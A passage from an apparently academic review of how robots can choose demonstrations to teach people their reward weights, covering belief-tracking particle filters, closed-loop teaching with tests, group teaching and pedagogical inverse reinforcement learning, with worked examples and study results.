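5. Add these to the limits that already define B, and measure the area that would remain after the demonstration.
6. Show the demonstration with the largest ratio of the area before to the area after.
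7. Replace B with the reduced set, draw new samples, and continue until no demonstration would reduce it further.

Lee (2024), in *Improving the Transparency of Agent Decision Making to Humans Using Demonstrations*, explains why the measure is a ratio of areas instead of a difference. If someone is already sure about one weight but unsure about another, the area of B is small, so subtracting areas would make even a large gain in knowledge look minor. The ratio matters for comparing gains between rounds. Within a single round, the ratio and the difference always pick the same demonstration, because both favour the smallest remaining area.

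The method still assumes an exceptionally good reasoner. With enough samples, its imagined learner rules out every belief under which the robot's route would not have been best. Lee, Simmons and Admoni (2024), in *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency*, acknowledge that this exact model can't handle someone who fails to apply a lesson the model assumes they have learned. B must also contain the true weights from the start, or the demonstrations will eventually rule out everything in it.

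### Two people and two streets

Take three sampled beliefs about the cost of mud, with each step costing 1 point.

| Believed cost of mud | Expected on the first street (two-step detour) | Expected on the second street (four-step detour) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Through the mud | Through the mud |
| 3 | Detour | Through the mud |
| 6 | Detour | Detour |
| What the robot does | Detour | Through the mud |

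The first street surprises only someone who believes the penalty for mud is 1 point. By comparing it with the route they expected, they can infer that the penalty is at least 2. The second street surprises only someone who believes the penalty is 6, and they can infer in the same way that it is at most 4. Someone who believes the penalty is 3 learns nothing from either street because they already predict both correctly.

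To apply the method to a whole set of beliefs, we leave out recharging. The possible weights then lie on a circle, and each mud penalty is the tangent of an angle on it. A penalty of 2 points is at 63.4 degrees and a penalty of 4 is at 76.0. Someone who is sure only that steps carry a penalty and that mud isn't a bonus considers any angle from 0 to 90 degrees possible. A second person has seen wheels clog and is already sure that the mud penalty is at least 2 points. The table gives the size of the range that each person still considers possible.

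| | Before | After the first street only | After the second street only | After both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows only that mud isn't a bonus | 90° | 26.6° | 76.0° | 12.5° |
| Already sure that mud costs at least 2 | 26.6° | 26.6° | 12.5° | 12.5° |

The method shows the first person the two-step detour, which shrinks the range by a factor of 3.4, and then the walk through the mud, which halves what is left. It shows the second person only the walk through the mud, because they would learn nothing from the detour. The set-cover algorithm would show both people both demonstrations, because it needs both limits.

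The order depends on how the method measures the range. If it treated all mud penalties from 0 to 10 points as equally likely for the first person, the detour would leave 8 points of that range possible and the walk through the mud only 4, so the walk would come first. Measuring area on a sphere is therefore itself a prior belief, and nobody has shown that it matches how people spread their uncertainty.

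People don't always draw even the simplest of these conclusions. Narayan looked through wrong answers from an earlier study that used the same lessons about a delivery robot. In one test, most of the wrong answers had the robot going through mud that it would have avoided, as if the penalty for mud were smaller than the penalty for two steps.

### Predicting which tests people will find hard

The same reasoning can predict which of the robot's routes a person will find hard to guess. In 2021, Lee and colleagues predicted the difficulty of each test from the size of the range of weights that lead to the right answer. A test with a large range should be easy, since someone can be wrong about the weights and still predict the route. People correctly answered 89 per cent of the tests classed as easy, 68 per cent of the medium ones and 36 per cent of the hard ones.

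But a large patch doesn't help someone whose beliefs lie outside it. The 2022 measure therefore defines difficulty as one divided by the share of B that overlaps with the weights that give the right answer. Suppose the first person in the table has seen only the two-step detour and now has to predict the robot's route on the second street. 84 per cent of the beliefs they held at the start would give the right answer, so the test is easy by the old measure. Only 47 per cent of the beliefs they still hold would, so seeing the detour has made the test harder for them.

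### What happened when 216 people tried it

Lee and colleagues tested both ideas online in 2022. They recruited 216 people and excluded four whose results were far below the rest. Each person learned about three robots. One was the delivery robot, another crossed two kinds of tile with different penalties, and the third could reduce the penalty for each step by picking up a skateboard or following a path. Participants knew which features mattered but had to infer the weights from five demonstrations, or seven for the skateboard robot. They then predicted the robot's route in six new settings.

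Half the participants saw demonstrations chosen according to what a person would expect. The other half saw demonstrations chosen by the 2021 method, which uses one-action changes and ends with the set-cover demonstrations. Within each half, some people also learned about the features gradually. In the delivery task, they first saw trips that revealed only how mud compares with steps, then how recharging compares with steps, and finally trade-offs among all three.

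The difficulty measure again predicted people's results. They got 86 per cent of the easy tests right, 71 per cent of the medium ones and 40 per cent of the hard ones, and were less confident about the harder tests. The figures were similar in 2021, when the measure ignored beliefs, so they don't show that including beliefs improved it, although the tasks had changed somewhat. Lee and colleagues also rated the tests' difficulty using the same B for everyone, which assumed only that people had learned whether each weight was positive or negative.

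Choosing demonstrations based on participants' expectations did not significantly improve overall accuracy (p = 0.49). It lowered accuracy on easy tests from 90 to 83 per cent (p = 0.002) and raised it on hard tests from 37 to 44 per cent (p = 0.048). Participants who saw these demonstrations also reported more mental effort, replayed them slightly more often and took longer over each test. They didn't rate them as significantly more informative.

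The averages hide a large difference between groups. The table gives the share of routes that people predicted correctly.

| How the demonstrations were chosen | Easy tests | Hard tests | All tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 method | 0.91 | 0.39 | 0.67 |
| 2021 method, features introduced gradually | 0.88 | 0.35 | 0.66 |
| By expectations | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.63 |
| By expectations, features introduced gradually | 0.91 | 0.45 | 0.68 |

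The whole loss on easy tests comes from the group that saw demonstrations chosen based on expectations without a gradual introduction of features. The group that received both, as Lee and colleagues proposed, did as well as any other group on the easy tests and scored highest on the hard ones. It also reported the most effort. Its lead in overall accuracy could be due to chance (p = 0.12 for differences between the four groups).

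### Why the gains and losses may have appeared

In their 2024 paper, Lee and colleagues suggest that the first few demonstrations differed too much from what people expected and were hard to take in, and that the lessons may have moved on from the early ideas too quickly. The table gives this some support, since the loss disappeared when people learned about fewer weights at a time. But introducing features gradually had no significant effect across the whole study (p = 0.18).

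The group that did badly on easy tests also saw a modified set of demonstrations. In two of the tasks, the method would have finished early for this group, so the researchers kept the number of demonstrations equal by having the method choose ones with 70 per cent of the largest possible gain. Each demonstration should therefore have ruled out less, so if pace was the problem, it was probably because people had to learn about several weights at once.

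Lee later found that the differences in accuracy were significant only for the skateboard robot, and the difference in mental effort was significant only for the robot that crossed tiles. With the skateboard robot, choosing demonstrations based on expectations raised accuracy on hard tests from 27 to 49 per cent and lowered it on easy ones from 77 to 59 per cent. Both effects remained significant after a correction for multiple comparisons, but Lee hadn't planned this analysis in advance. For the delivery robot, the example that motivated the method, choosing based on expectations made no significant difference.

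The skateboard task is harder because a person must compare whole trips to decide whether fetching the skateboard is worth the detour, and the totals may differ by only a fraction of a point. Narayan's participants also did worse with a skateboard robot than with a delivery robot. A simple trade-off between mud and steps may leave little room for better teaching, so modelling expectations could help more in complicated tasks. This hypothesis is reasonable, but one task out of three is weak evidence for it.

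Lee also suggests that people may have been imitating the demonstrations. Someone who has worked out the weights precisely enough to pass a hard test should find the easy ones simple, yet the gains on hard tests came with losses on easy ones. Demonstrations relevant to easy tests tended to come early and those relevant to hard tests late, so people may have remembered and reproduced the later ones better. The 2021 results also fit imitation, because people who saw only highly informative demonstrations did best on the tests most like those demonstrations. Lage and colleagues found that people reason in different ways even within the same task, and recommend involving the user in choosing the examples.

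Imitation would also help explain why the choice of demonstrations had any effect. Lee and colleagues made sure that all four sets ruled out equally many weights by the end. A learner who applied every inequality perfectly would therefore have finished with equally precise beliefs in every group, regardless of the order. The sequence can only matter to people who aren't ideal learners, even though the method uses an ideal learner to plan it.

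### Beliefs that the study assumed

The study only weakly tests whether modelling a person's beliefs helps, because the researchers never asked participants what they believed. They initially assumed only that participants knew each step reduced the reward, then updated this assumption as if each person had drawn every available conclusion from each demonstration. They used the same selection procedure for everyone in a group, whether or not a participant had understood the previous demonstration. They also replaced mud and batteries with coloured shapes so that participants' ordinary opinions about mud and batteries wouldn't interfere.

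In the 2021 experiments, the robot could quit immediately if finishing its task wasn't worthwhile. Demonstrations of quitting often produced a single inequality, so the researchers classed them as uninformative and easy to predict, but people in pilot tests found them very difficult. Lee thinks they came in expecting a robot to try to finish its job, so they considered how it would do so but not whether it would. A set of possible weights can't represent this expectation, because it concerns which actions a person thinks of. The researchers removed the option to quit from later studies.

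Other researchers have also begun tailoring demonstrations to the individual. Qian, Huang and Unhelkar, in *PPS*, propose personalised summaries of an agent's behaviour. A paper in the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) treats choosing demonstrations as a series of decisions tailored to the user's belief, but leaves comparisons with existing methods and experiments with people for later. Lee and colleagues more directly tested people between demonstrations, so that the teacher could use wrong answers to correct its estimate of what they believed.

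## Keeping track of a person's beliefs while teaching

A teacher who plans every demonstration in advance has to guess what the person will learn from each one. The method that Lee and colleagues tested in 2022 assumes that the person draws every available conclusion. If the person misses one, the plan doesn't change, so the later demonstrations are designed for someone who knows more.

Suppose someone has seen the delivery robot take two extra steps to avoid mud on one street, and go through the mud on another, where a detour would take four extra steps. According to the plan, they now know that the penalty for mud is between 2 and 4 points. The teacher then tests them on a third street with a two-step detour, and they send the robot through the mud, which is best only if the penalty is 2 points or less.

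A teacher who keeps a set of the reward weights that haven't been ruled out can't use this answer. The first demonstration ruled out every penalty below 2 and the answer rules out every penalty above 2, so only a penalty of exactly 2 remains. As Lee explains in the 2024 thesis, two opposite versions of the same constraint can't be reconciled. But if the teacher ignores the answer, they lose the only direct evidence of what this person believes.

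### Beliefs as particles on a sphere

Lee and colleagues replaced the set of surviving weights with a particle filter. Each particle is a complete set of reward weights that the person might believe the robot has. The particles lie on the sphere of possible weights, and each has a probability that the person holds that belief. Before the first demonstration, the only assumption is that the person expects steps to lower the robot's reward.

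Each demonstration or wrong answer then produces constraints. For a demonstration, the filter compares the robot's route with the routes the person probably expected, which can give several constraints. For a wrong answer, it compares the person's route with the right one. This gives a single constraint, satisfied by the beliefs under which the person's route would have been at least as good. The filter multiplies the probability of a particle at position x by

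1, if n · x ≥ 0

exp(κ n · x), if n · x < 0

and rescales the results to add up to one. Here n is a vector of length one that points into the side consistent with the evidence, so n · x is zero on the boundary and −1 at the farthest point on the wrong side. (The published formula also has constants that make it a proper probability density, but they don't affect how particles compare with each other.)

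The rule treats all consistent beliefs alike because a two-step detour fits a mud penalty of 3 as well as a penalty of 30. An inconsistent belief just over the boundary loses little probability, and one farther away loses more. κ sets how steep this drop is. At κ = 0 the person learns nothing, and as κ grows the rule approaches strict elimination. Lee and colleagues chose κ = 2 by trial. At that setting, even the most contradictory belief keeps 14 per cent of its probability before rescaling, so later evidence can bring it back.

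After many updates, a few particles can hold nearly all the probability, leaving the rest useless. The filter detects this with the effective number of particles, 1/Σp², where p is each particle's probability. This equals the actual number if all are equally probable, and 1 if a single particle has all the probability. When it falls too low, the filter draws a new population, copying the more probable particles more often and shifting the copies slightly at random. Doing this too often would cluster the particles too tightly to track a person who changes their mind. The learner that Huang and colleagues modelled in their driving study had no such step. It kept a fixed list of candidate rewards and changed only their probabilities.

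Sometimes an answer is inconsistent with almost every particle. If the total probability drops below a threshold before rescaling, the filter resets by scattering new particles over the beliefs that fit the answer. Lee and colleagues borrowed this reset from robot navigation, where a robot must work out its position from scratch after someone picks it up and moves it.

The filter also supplies the expectations that the 2022 method needs to choose a demonstration. It picks 25 beliefs spread over the plausible particles and looks up the route that each one predicts. To make this fast enough for a live lesson, the researchers computed the best policy for 2,500 points on the sphere in advance and matched each particle to the nearest point.

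### From a wrong answer to a retest

The table follows the person from the opening example, using only three particles and leaving out recharging. The three beliefs start out equally probable, and κ is 2.

| | Mud costs 1 | Mud costs 3 (true) | Mud costs 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| After the two-step detour | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| After the walk through mud | 0.22 | 0.42 | 0.36 |
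| After the wrong answer | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.27 |
| After a second two-step detour | 0.19 | 0.50 | 0.31 |

Strict elimination would have removed all three beliefs by the fourth row. The filter instead raises the probability that the person thinks the penalty for mud is small, though the true value remains the most probable. It would take three such answers for a penalty of 1 point to become the most probable belief. This gradual updating is sensible if people often slip, but it makes the filter slow to detect a firm misunderstanding.

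In the full procedure, the wrong answer also changes what happens next:

1. The person immediately sees how their route differed from the robot's.
2. They watch a remedial demonstration of the point they missed, in a setting with little clutter.
3. They take another test on the same point, this time in a cluttered setting that looks unlike the demonstrations, so that copying is harder.
4. If they fail again, they get further tests with feedback, but no more demonstrations, until they answer correctly.
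5. The next lesson begins.

The missed point comes from comparing the person's route with the right one, so the lesson may never have covered it. Step 4 relies on the testing effect, a finding from education research that people learn from taking tests as well as from studying.

### What 206 recruits learned

Lee and colleagues tried this online with 206 people. Everyone learned about the delivery robot and the skateboard robot, again with coloured shapes in place of the objects. One group only watched demonstrations, chosen in advance by the 2022 method. A second also took a test after each lesson and received feedback, and a third went through the full loop. The researchers excluded two people from the third group, one because they never failed a test and so saw no remedial teaching, and the other because they needed an extreme number of attempts. That left 68 people in each group.

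Each group had a median of 11 demonstrations and tests combined for the delivery robot and 22 for the skateboard robot. Afterwards, everyone predicted each robot's route in six new settings. The table gives the average regret, or lost reward.

| Teaching | Delivery robot | Skateboard robot | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 0.21 | 0.62 | 0.42 |
| With tests and feedback | 0.16 | 0.41 | 0.29 |
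| Full loop | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.24 |

Overall regret was 43 per cent lower with the full loop than with demonstrations only (p = 0.027). The middle group did not differ significantly from either. Most of the gain came from the skateboard robot, where the difference between the full loop and demonstrations only was significant on its own (p = 0.014).

Regret is easier to interpret in terms of mistakes. With the delivery robot's weights scaled to length one, a needless walk through mud adds 0.64 to regret and a wasted step adds 0.21. People who only watched demonstrations therefore had regret equivalent to about one wasted step per test, and people in the full loop about three quarters of a step. For the skateboard robot, a wasted step on foot adds 0.72, so the two columns aren't directly comparable. However, people found the skateboard robot's lessons more taxing and felt they understood it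 less, which suggests that it is harder to learn about.

The result depends on the measure. Lee reports that counting right and wrong answers showed no significant differences, which is why the researchers used regret. The full loop may have made people's mistakes smaller without making them much rarer. Regret is a reasonable measure, and dividing it by the reward of the best route didn't change the findings. But the p-value of 0.027 is less convincing because the researchers chose regret after seeing the results of the simpler count.

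People didn't notice the benefit. The groups gave similar ratings of how well they understood the robots (p = 0.41) and of how much each demonstration or test had helped. With the skateboard robot, the middle group rated the teaching less usable than the group that only watched did (2.64 vs. 3.21 out of 5). Several people in the middle group asked for more demonstrations. Being shown a mistake without getting further help may be more frustrating than not knowing about it.

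### What made the difference

The full loop adds several things at once, and the study design can't separate their effects. People who only watched demonstrations had no practice predicting routes before the final tests, while the others did. The full loop also gave more teaching to people who struggled and less to those who didn't, since only the median amount of teaching was equal across groups. The particle filter chose the remedial demonstrations and tests, and no group received remedial lessons chosen without it, so the study doesn't show that modelling people's beliefs helped. With the delivery robot, tests and feedback alone did as well as the full loop.

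The researchers also had to run the full-loop group first, to find out how many demonstrations and tests to give the other groups. Any difference between earlier and later recruits could therefore have affected the comparison.

Asking people what they believe would be a more direct check of the filter. At the end, participants guessed the robot's reward weights, and Lee checked whether they had the signs right, meaning whether each feature added to the reward or subtracted from it. Among people who had completed the full loop, 28 of 68 got signs wrong for the delivery robot and 31 of 68 for the skateboard robot. These people had passed tests on each lesson, so the filter would normally have estimated their beliefs to be close to the true weights. Some may have understood the robot but found it hard to express that in numbers. Lee sees the errors as further evidence that people don't carry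 out inverse reinforcement learning the way the algorithm does.

### Telling people the reward weights

A designer who knows the weights could simply state them. Lee cites earlier work by Sanneman and Shah in which stating them worked better than showing demonstrations chosen without a model of the learner. The thesis therefore compares the full loop, a bar chart of the weights, and the two together. People who received the weights could see them throughout, including during the final tests.

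| Teaching | Regret, delivery robot | Regret, skateboard robot | Felt understanding (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights only | 0.25 | 1.07 | 4.21 |
| Full loop | 0.16 | 0.33 | 3.65 |
| Both | 0.12 | 0.32 | 4.19 |

People who had only the weights made the worst predictions, with an overall regret of 0.66 against 0.24 for the full loop (p < 0.001), but they rated their understanding of the robots higher than people in the full loop rated theirs. They gave these ratings before the final tests, which might have changed their minds. Adding the weights to the full loop made people feel they understood the robots better but did not significantly improve their predictions.

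The comparison favours the full loop because the people who saw only the weights had no examples, practice or feedback. They went straight from an information page to a few rating questions and then the tests. A fairer comparison would have let them practise too. The full loop's average regrets are identical to those in the previous study, so both comparisons appear to use the same full-loop group of 68 people.

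Even so, the result reveals a problem for any method that infers beliefs from test answers. People who could see the weights had nothing left to infer about the reward, but they still lost 1.07 per test with the skateboard robot, or about one and a half steps on foot, because they had trouble working out the best route. The particle filter cannot represent this, because it treats every wrong answer as evidence of a wrong belief about the weights. If someone knows the exact penalty for mud but miscounts the steps, the filter will infer that they think the penalty is small, and the remedial lesson will teach them something they already know. The teacher then misreads the learner in the same way that a machine watching a person can mistake errors in decision-making for evidence about the person's goals.

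The gap between feeling informed and predicting well also matters for more recent work on written explanations. In *From Actions to Words*, Admoni, Hallak and colleagues (2026) used a language model to summarise an agent's behaviour in prose, and 75.5 per cent of participants preferred these summaries to demonstrations. In the comparison, as described in an earlier version of the paper (2025), people watched two minutes of an agent in a small grid world and then judged written and video summaries of three agents, one that pursued its goal, one that was short-sighted and one that acted at random. The study also tested whether people could identify the agents' behaviour, which is better evidence of understanding than their preference. The videos came from a standard method that doesn't model the viewer's beliefs, so the preference is weak evidence about demonstrations chosen by a method that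 does.

### Quizzes that estimate what a person expects

Qian and colleagues came closer to isolating the belief model. Their method keeps a list of policies the person might expect from the robot, each with a probability, and alternates between quizzes and examples. In each quiz, the person sees a situation and predicts what the robot will do next. Qian and colleagues also considered asking people to describe their expectations, but found that people often couldn't, and that descriptions were hard to turn into probabilities.

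The method picks the question whose answer should best reveal which policy the person has in mind. In the mud example, a question about a two-step detour can separate someone who thinks the penalty for mud is 1 point from someone who thinks it is 3, but it can't separate 3 from 6. The method would use a question about a four-step detour for that. It assumes that the person answers every question in a quiz using the same policy, and shifts its estimate towards the policy that best explains the answers.

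It also allows for the possibility that an example doesn't sink in. If p is the probability that the person understands an example e, their new belief in a policy π is

b(π | e) = p × (belief after a Bayesian update on e) + (1 − p) × (belief before e)

Suppose someone gives the robot's real policy a probability of 0.2, then sees an example that rules out all the others. A perfect learner would raise the probability to 1. With p = 0.5, the estimate moves halfway there, to 0.6, and with p = 0.25, a quarter of the way, to 0.4. The method starts at p = 0.5 and then sets p to the share of quiz questions the person has answered correctly. Unlike Lee's fixed κ, this adapts the pace to the person. But a quick learner who arrives with the wrong expectations will fail the first quiz, which lowers p just as it would for someone who doesn't understand examples.

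To test the estimates, Qian and colleagues told 33 people online what a robot would do, then checked whether the method could identify the policy they had described from people's answers to three quizzes of four questions each. For a rescue robot with 24 candidate policies, the method identified the right one for 12 people and a very similar one for 7 more. For a robot that chose between doors, with 32 candidates, it identified the right one for only 2 people, hardly better than guessing, and a very similar one for 12. People answered only about half of the door questions in line with the description, so many of them may not have held the belief the researchers had tried to give them, which may partly explain the weaker result.

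A second experiment tested the teaching itself, with 30 people at Rice University. Everyone first saw the same six examples of a robot's behaviour, and then were told that a software update might have changed it. They had to work out the new behaviour from six more examples, with quizzes in between. The quiz answers helped determine which examples half of the participants saw, but had no effect on the examples shown to the other half.

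The people given personalised examples scored higher both at predicting single actions and at ranking the robot's priorities. Both groups took quizzes, so practice alone can't explain the difference, although it could in the study by Lee and colleagues. The method also had to handle real expectations, because people had just learned how the old robot behaved. But each group had only 15 people, so a few unusually good or bad learners could account for much of the difference, and the result needs repeating with more people.

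### Showing what would most increase belief in the truth

A list of candidate policies or rewards fails if the right one isn't on it, and a longer list takes more computation. *ToM4AI 2025*, a workshop volume edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues, includes a method by Choudhury, Miura and Zilberstein that avoids a list. It draws samples from everything the person might believe about the reward, and scores each action the robot could show them by

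P(a | s, true reward) / average of P(a | s, R) over the sampled rewards R

The numerator is how likely the robot is to take action a in state s, and the denominator is how likely the person thinks that action is, both under the Boltzmann rule. By Bayes' theorem, seeing the action multiplies the person's belief in the true reward by this ratio. An action scores well if it is typical of the robot and surprising to this person.

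Take again the learner with equal priors on mud costs of 1, 3 and 5 points, and the one who favours cheap mud, with priors of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. With β = 1, the scores are:

| | Two-step detour | Walk through mud to save four steps |
|---|---|---|
| Equal priors | 1.12 | 1.12 |
| Prior that favours cheap mud | 1.91 | 0.85 |

The demonstrations are equally useful to the first person, but the walk through mud misleads the second, as before. A teacher using this score would show the second person the detour and hold back the walk through mud until their beliefs had changed.

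The scores change with every action the person sees, so Choudhury, Miura and Zilberstein treat the lesson as a planning problem. The teacher looks for the sequence of actions with the highest discounted total score, and updates the person's simulated beliefs by Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning. In a toy grid world with three goals, the simulated beliefs ended up closer to the true rewards. The method has no equivalent of a quiz, so if a real person learns less than the simulation predicts, the simulated beliefs will drift from the person's actual beliefs, as in the 2022 method.

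### Letting people ask for demonstrations

People can also correct the teacher's estimate of their beliefs by choosing which examples to see. Qian and Unhelkar (2022), in *Evaluating the Role of Interactivity on Improving Transparency in Autonomous Agents*, combined examples chosen by an algorithm with ones people requested by asking what the robot would do in a particular situation. They compared this mixture with each approach alone on three tasks. People learned more from the mixture than from the algorithm's choices alone. Interactive teaching also reduced the time people needed to understand the robot accurately, and they preferred it.

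Requests are useful partly because the algorithm's model of the person is crude. Qian and Unhelkar generated possible beliefs by shuffling the robot's true weights among its features. For the delivery robot, with weights of −3, 3.5 and −1, this would give six candidates. One is correct, and in another the robot gains from mud and loses from recharging. If someone knows that mud is bad for the robot but thinks the penalty is twice its true size, their belief isn't among the six, so the algorithm can't plan for it. That person can still ask what the robot does when a detour takes five steps.

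But people ask only about gaps they know they have. In Lee's comparison, people who had seen only the weights felt confident and made the worst predictions, so they would probably have stopped asking too soon. Lee suggests that a teacher should test people's understanding instead of relying on how well they think they understand. In a later paper, *Interactively Explaining Robot Policies to Humans*, Qian and Unhelkar extend interactive teaching to training with physical robots, which most earlier research on such teaching had left out.

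### Teaching a group

A robot that joins an emergency team may have to explain its behavior to everyone at once. In *Adaptive group machine teaching for human group inverse reinforcement learning*, Jayaraman, Steinfeld and colleagues describe a robot that fetches supplies after an earthquake and avoids rubble if the detour isn't too long. Volunteers and professionals watch the same demonstrations but may learn different things from them.

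The method keeps a particle filter for each team member, like the one in the closed-loop study. Two more filters represent the team's common knowledge, which is what everyone knows, and its joint knowledge, which is what at least one member knows. To update common knowledge, the method multiplies each particle's probability by the factors from every member's answers. For joint knowledge, it uses only the factors from the member whose answers fit that particle best.

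Suppose three people start with equal priors on mud costs of 1, 3 and 6, and take a test with a two-step detour. Two correctly predict the detour, and one sends the robot through the mud. If each answer counts as a constraint, the filters with κ = 2 give:

| | Mud costs 1 | Mud costs 3 (true) | Mud costs 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each person who was right | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| The person who was wrong | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
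| Common knowledge | 0.18 | 0.47 | 0.35 |
| Joint knowledge | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Neither team filter behaves as its name suggests. Common knowledge should be no better than what the least informed member knows, but here the common-knowledge filter gives the true cost a higher probability than any member does. Multiplying the factors treats the three answers as evidence about one person's beliefs, so the two right answers outweigh the wrong one. The test doesn't change the joint filter, because each of the three beliefs fits somebody's answer perfectly. The common-knowledge problem comes from the soft update that lets a filter handle one person's contradictions. It wouldn't arise with strict constraints, since repeating a constraint has no effect.

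Jayaraman and colleagues plan to compare demonstrations based on common knowledge, joint knowledge, the member who knows least and the member who knows most, with individual teaching as a baseline. They expect the team filters to reach a set standard, such as 80 per cent of possible knowledge, with the fewest demonstrations. Their model assumes that all members start with the same beliefs and differ only in how well they learn, but it could give each person a different prior, which a professional who has worked with such robots before would need. Teaching to the member who knows least avoids the outvoting problem because it relies on that person's own filter, but the rest of the team may see demonstrations they don't need.

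## Actions chosen to teach as well as to succeed

In nearly all the lessons described so far, the robot took its best route and the teacher chose only which trips to show. For example, the self-driving car in the study by Huang and colleagues drove as it would have with nobody watching.

A teacher can't always choose the situation, though. A robot arm that has to pick up one of two bottles can't rearrange the table first, but it can reach in a slightly roundabout way that makes its target obvious. A pedagogical demonstration like this is behaviour chosen partly to inform an observer, even if the agent does the task somewhat less well. Dragan (2017), in *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action*, contrasts teachers with experts using a map that has two places of equally high reward. An expert goes straight to the nearer one, which makes it hard for a learner who is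 watching to infer that the other is just as good, so a teacher visits both.

### Choosing examples by the belief they produce

The theory of such behaviour comes from research on teaching concepts. Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, model a teacher who knows the right concept h and chooses data d, such as a set of examples, to help a learner find it. The teacher picks d with probability

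P_teacher(d | h) ∝ P_learner(h | d)^α

where P_learner(h | d) is the learner's belief in the right concept after seeing d. The number α sets how strongly the teacher favours the most helpful data. At α = 0 the teacher picks at random among the data that fit the concept, and as α grows the teacher settles on whatever produces the strongest belief. Shafto and colleagues used α = 1 throughout, so data that produce twice the belief are twice as likely.

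Suppose the concept is "even numbers". The sets {2, 2, 2} and {2, 18, 202} both fit, and someone drawing even numbers at random from a fixed list would be equally likely to produce either. But a learner who saw the first set would probably conclude that the concept was "the number 2", so a helpful teacher picks the second.

What a learner believes after an example depends on what they believed before it, so the teacher needs a model of the learner's prior to apply this rule. Shafto and colleagues assume that teacher and learner share the same prior. They also argue that spreading the choice over several good examples is safer than always choosing the best one, which may turn out to be poor if the teacher is slightly wrong about the learner.

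To test the rule, they asked 18 students to teach the position of a rectangle on a screen by marking points inside or outside it. After adjusting for area, 87 per cent of the points inside were in the corners and 97 per cent of those outside were close to the edge, as the model predicts. Random choice would have scattered the points evenly. No real learner was present, so the students relied on their own idea of what a learner would infer.

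A teacher's idea of how the learner learns can be wrong. In *Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners*, Chuang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) recruited 791 people to train simulated dogs with rewards and punishments. An ideal teacher who knows how a dog learns needs 11 steps on average, whatever the dog's learning rate or interest in future rewards. People taught relatively well only when the dogs learned fast and cared little about future rewards, which suggests that they assumed the dogs were like this.

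### From examples to whole paths

In 2016, Ho, Littman and colleagues, in *Showing versus Doing*, applied the same rule to behaviour and called the result pedagogical inverse reinforcement learning. The example is now a whole path j, and the concept is a reward function R. The teacher works out what to do as follows:

1. For each possible reward function, calculate how likely an agent that is only doing the task would be to take each path. This is the product of the Boltzmann probabilities of its actions.
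2. For each path, use Bayes' theorem to calculate what a learner who saw it would believe about the reward.
3. Choose a path with probability proportional to P_learner(R | j)^α, where R is the true reward function.

The learner in step 2 assumes the path is ordinary behaviour, so the teacher plans for a learner doing standard Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning. Step 3 does not penalise costly paths. Cost matters only because the teacher excludes paths that exceed a maximum length or that would be too improbable, under every candidate reward, for an agent doing the task.

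Ho and colleagues always gave the learner a uniform prior, but the formula works with any prior, and changing the prior can reverse which action teaches better. On the street where the delivery robot can cross the mud or make a four-step detour, the true mud cost is 3 points, so crossing is better by one point. With β = 1, a robot that is only delivering a parcel takes the detour 27 per cent of the time. The table shows what a teaching robot with α = 1 would do for a learner with equal priors on mud costs of 1, 3 and 5, and for a learner with priors of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 on those costs.

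| Learner | Belief in the true cost before | After a walk through mud | After a four-step detour | Chance that the teacher takes the detour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal priors | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.41 |
| Favours cheap mud | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.70 |

The route that best teaches a learner with equal priors is also the best route to take. If the learner thinks the penalty for mud is small, though, the teacher usually takes a detour that isn't worth the extra steps.

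### What people do when asked to show

Ho and colleagues tested whether people teach in this way. In their first experiment, 59 people moved around a grid with three possible goals. The researchers told one group where the reward was and paid them for reaching it. The other group saw the instruction "Show your partner that the reward is at location X", and their bonus depended on how well a partner would do after watching them.

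Reaching a goal reveals where it is, but some routes reveal it sooner. If the goal is up and to the right, and another goal lies further along the bottom, someone who goes right first could be heading for either. People in the showing group took the clearer route on an average of 1.82 of every three trials in which one existed, compared with 1.05 for the others (p < 0.001). They also swerved more often on the way to the remaining goal (p = 0.03), which the model hadn't predicted.

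The second experiment, with 58 people, concerned reward weights. Orange, purple and cyan tiles could each be safe or deduct 2 points, giving eight possible reward functions. White tiles were always safe, and a yellow tile ended the round with a prize. Everyone knew which colours were safe. The showing group also knew that another person would learn by watching them and then apply that knowledge to a different grid.

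People who were only doing the task took efficient routes. People who were showing it to an observer walked over several safe colours, stayed on coloured tiles when white ones were available, and looped back and forth where two safe colours met. They revisited tiles 1.38 times on average, against 0.10 for the other group. The two groups earned about the same number of points (p = 0.80), because extra steps carried no penalty. The experiment shows that people will inform an observer when doing so takes only extra time, but it does not test whether they would give up reward for it.

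Ho and colleagues then gave the paths to a standard algorithm for finding the reward weights that make the observed behaviour most probable. Its estimates were closer to the true weights when it learned from showing than from doing, whether the paths came from people or from the model. The algorithm could assign a penalty of any size, while the model's imagined learner was limited to eight reward functions, so the paths helped a learner they weren't designed for.

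However, the researchers did not let the algorithm give a positive weight to any tile except the goal. Someone who loops over orange tiles looks as if they enjoy them, and the constraint kept the algorithm from wrongly drawing that conclusion. Without this constraint, a learner might have done worse with the showing paths than with the plain ones.

### When informing has a price

A later paper by Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2020), *Communication in Action*, again includes the task in the demonstrator's planning. The demonstrator has instrumental goals, such as reaching the yellow tile efficiently, and belief-directed goals, such as convincing the observer that orange is safe. Each action changes both the world and the observer's beliefs, and the demonstrator plans a sequence of actions that does well on both kinds of goal together.

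Ho and colleagues fitted this model to the behaviour of the 58 people in the tile experiment. For people showing the task, it fitted much better than a model with only instrumental goals, even when the simpler model could allow for more random behaviour. For people only doing the task, adding belief-directed goals did not significantly improve the fit (p = 0.15). New participants then watched the recordings and judged which colours were safe. Their odds of judging correctly were about 1.5 times as high when the demonstrator had been showing the task, which would raise a score of 75 per cent correct to 82 per cent.

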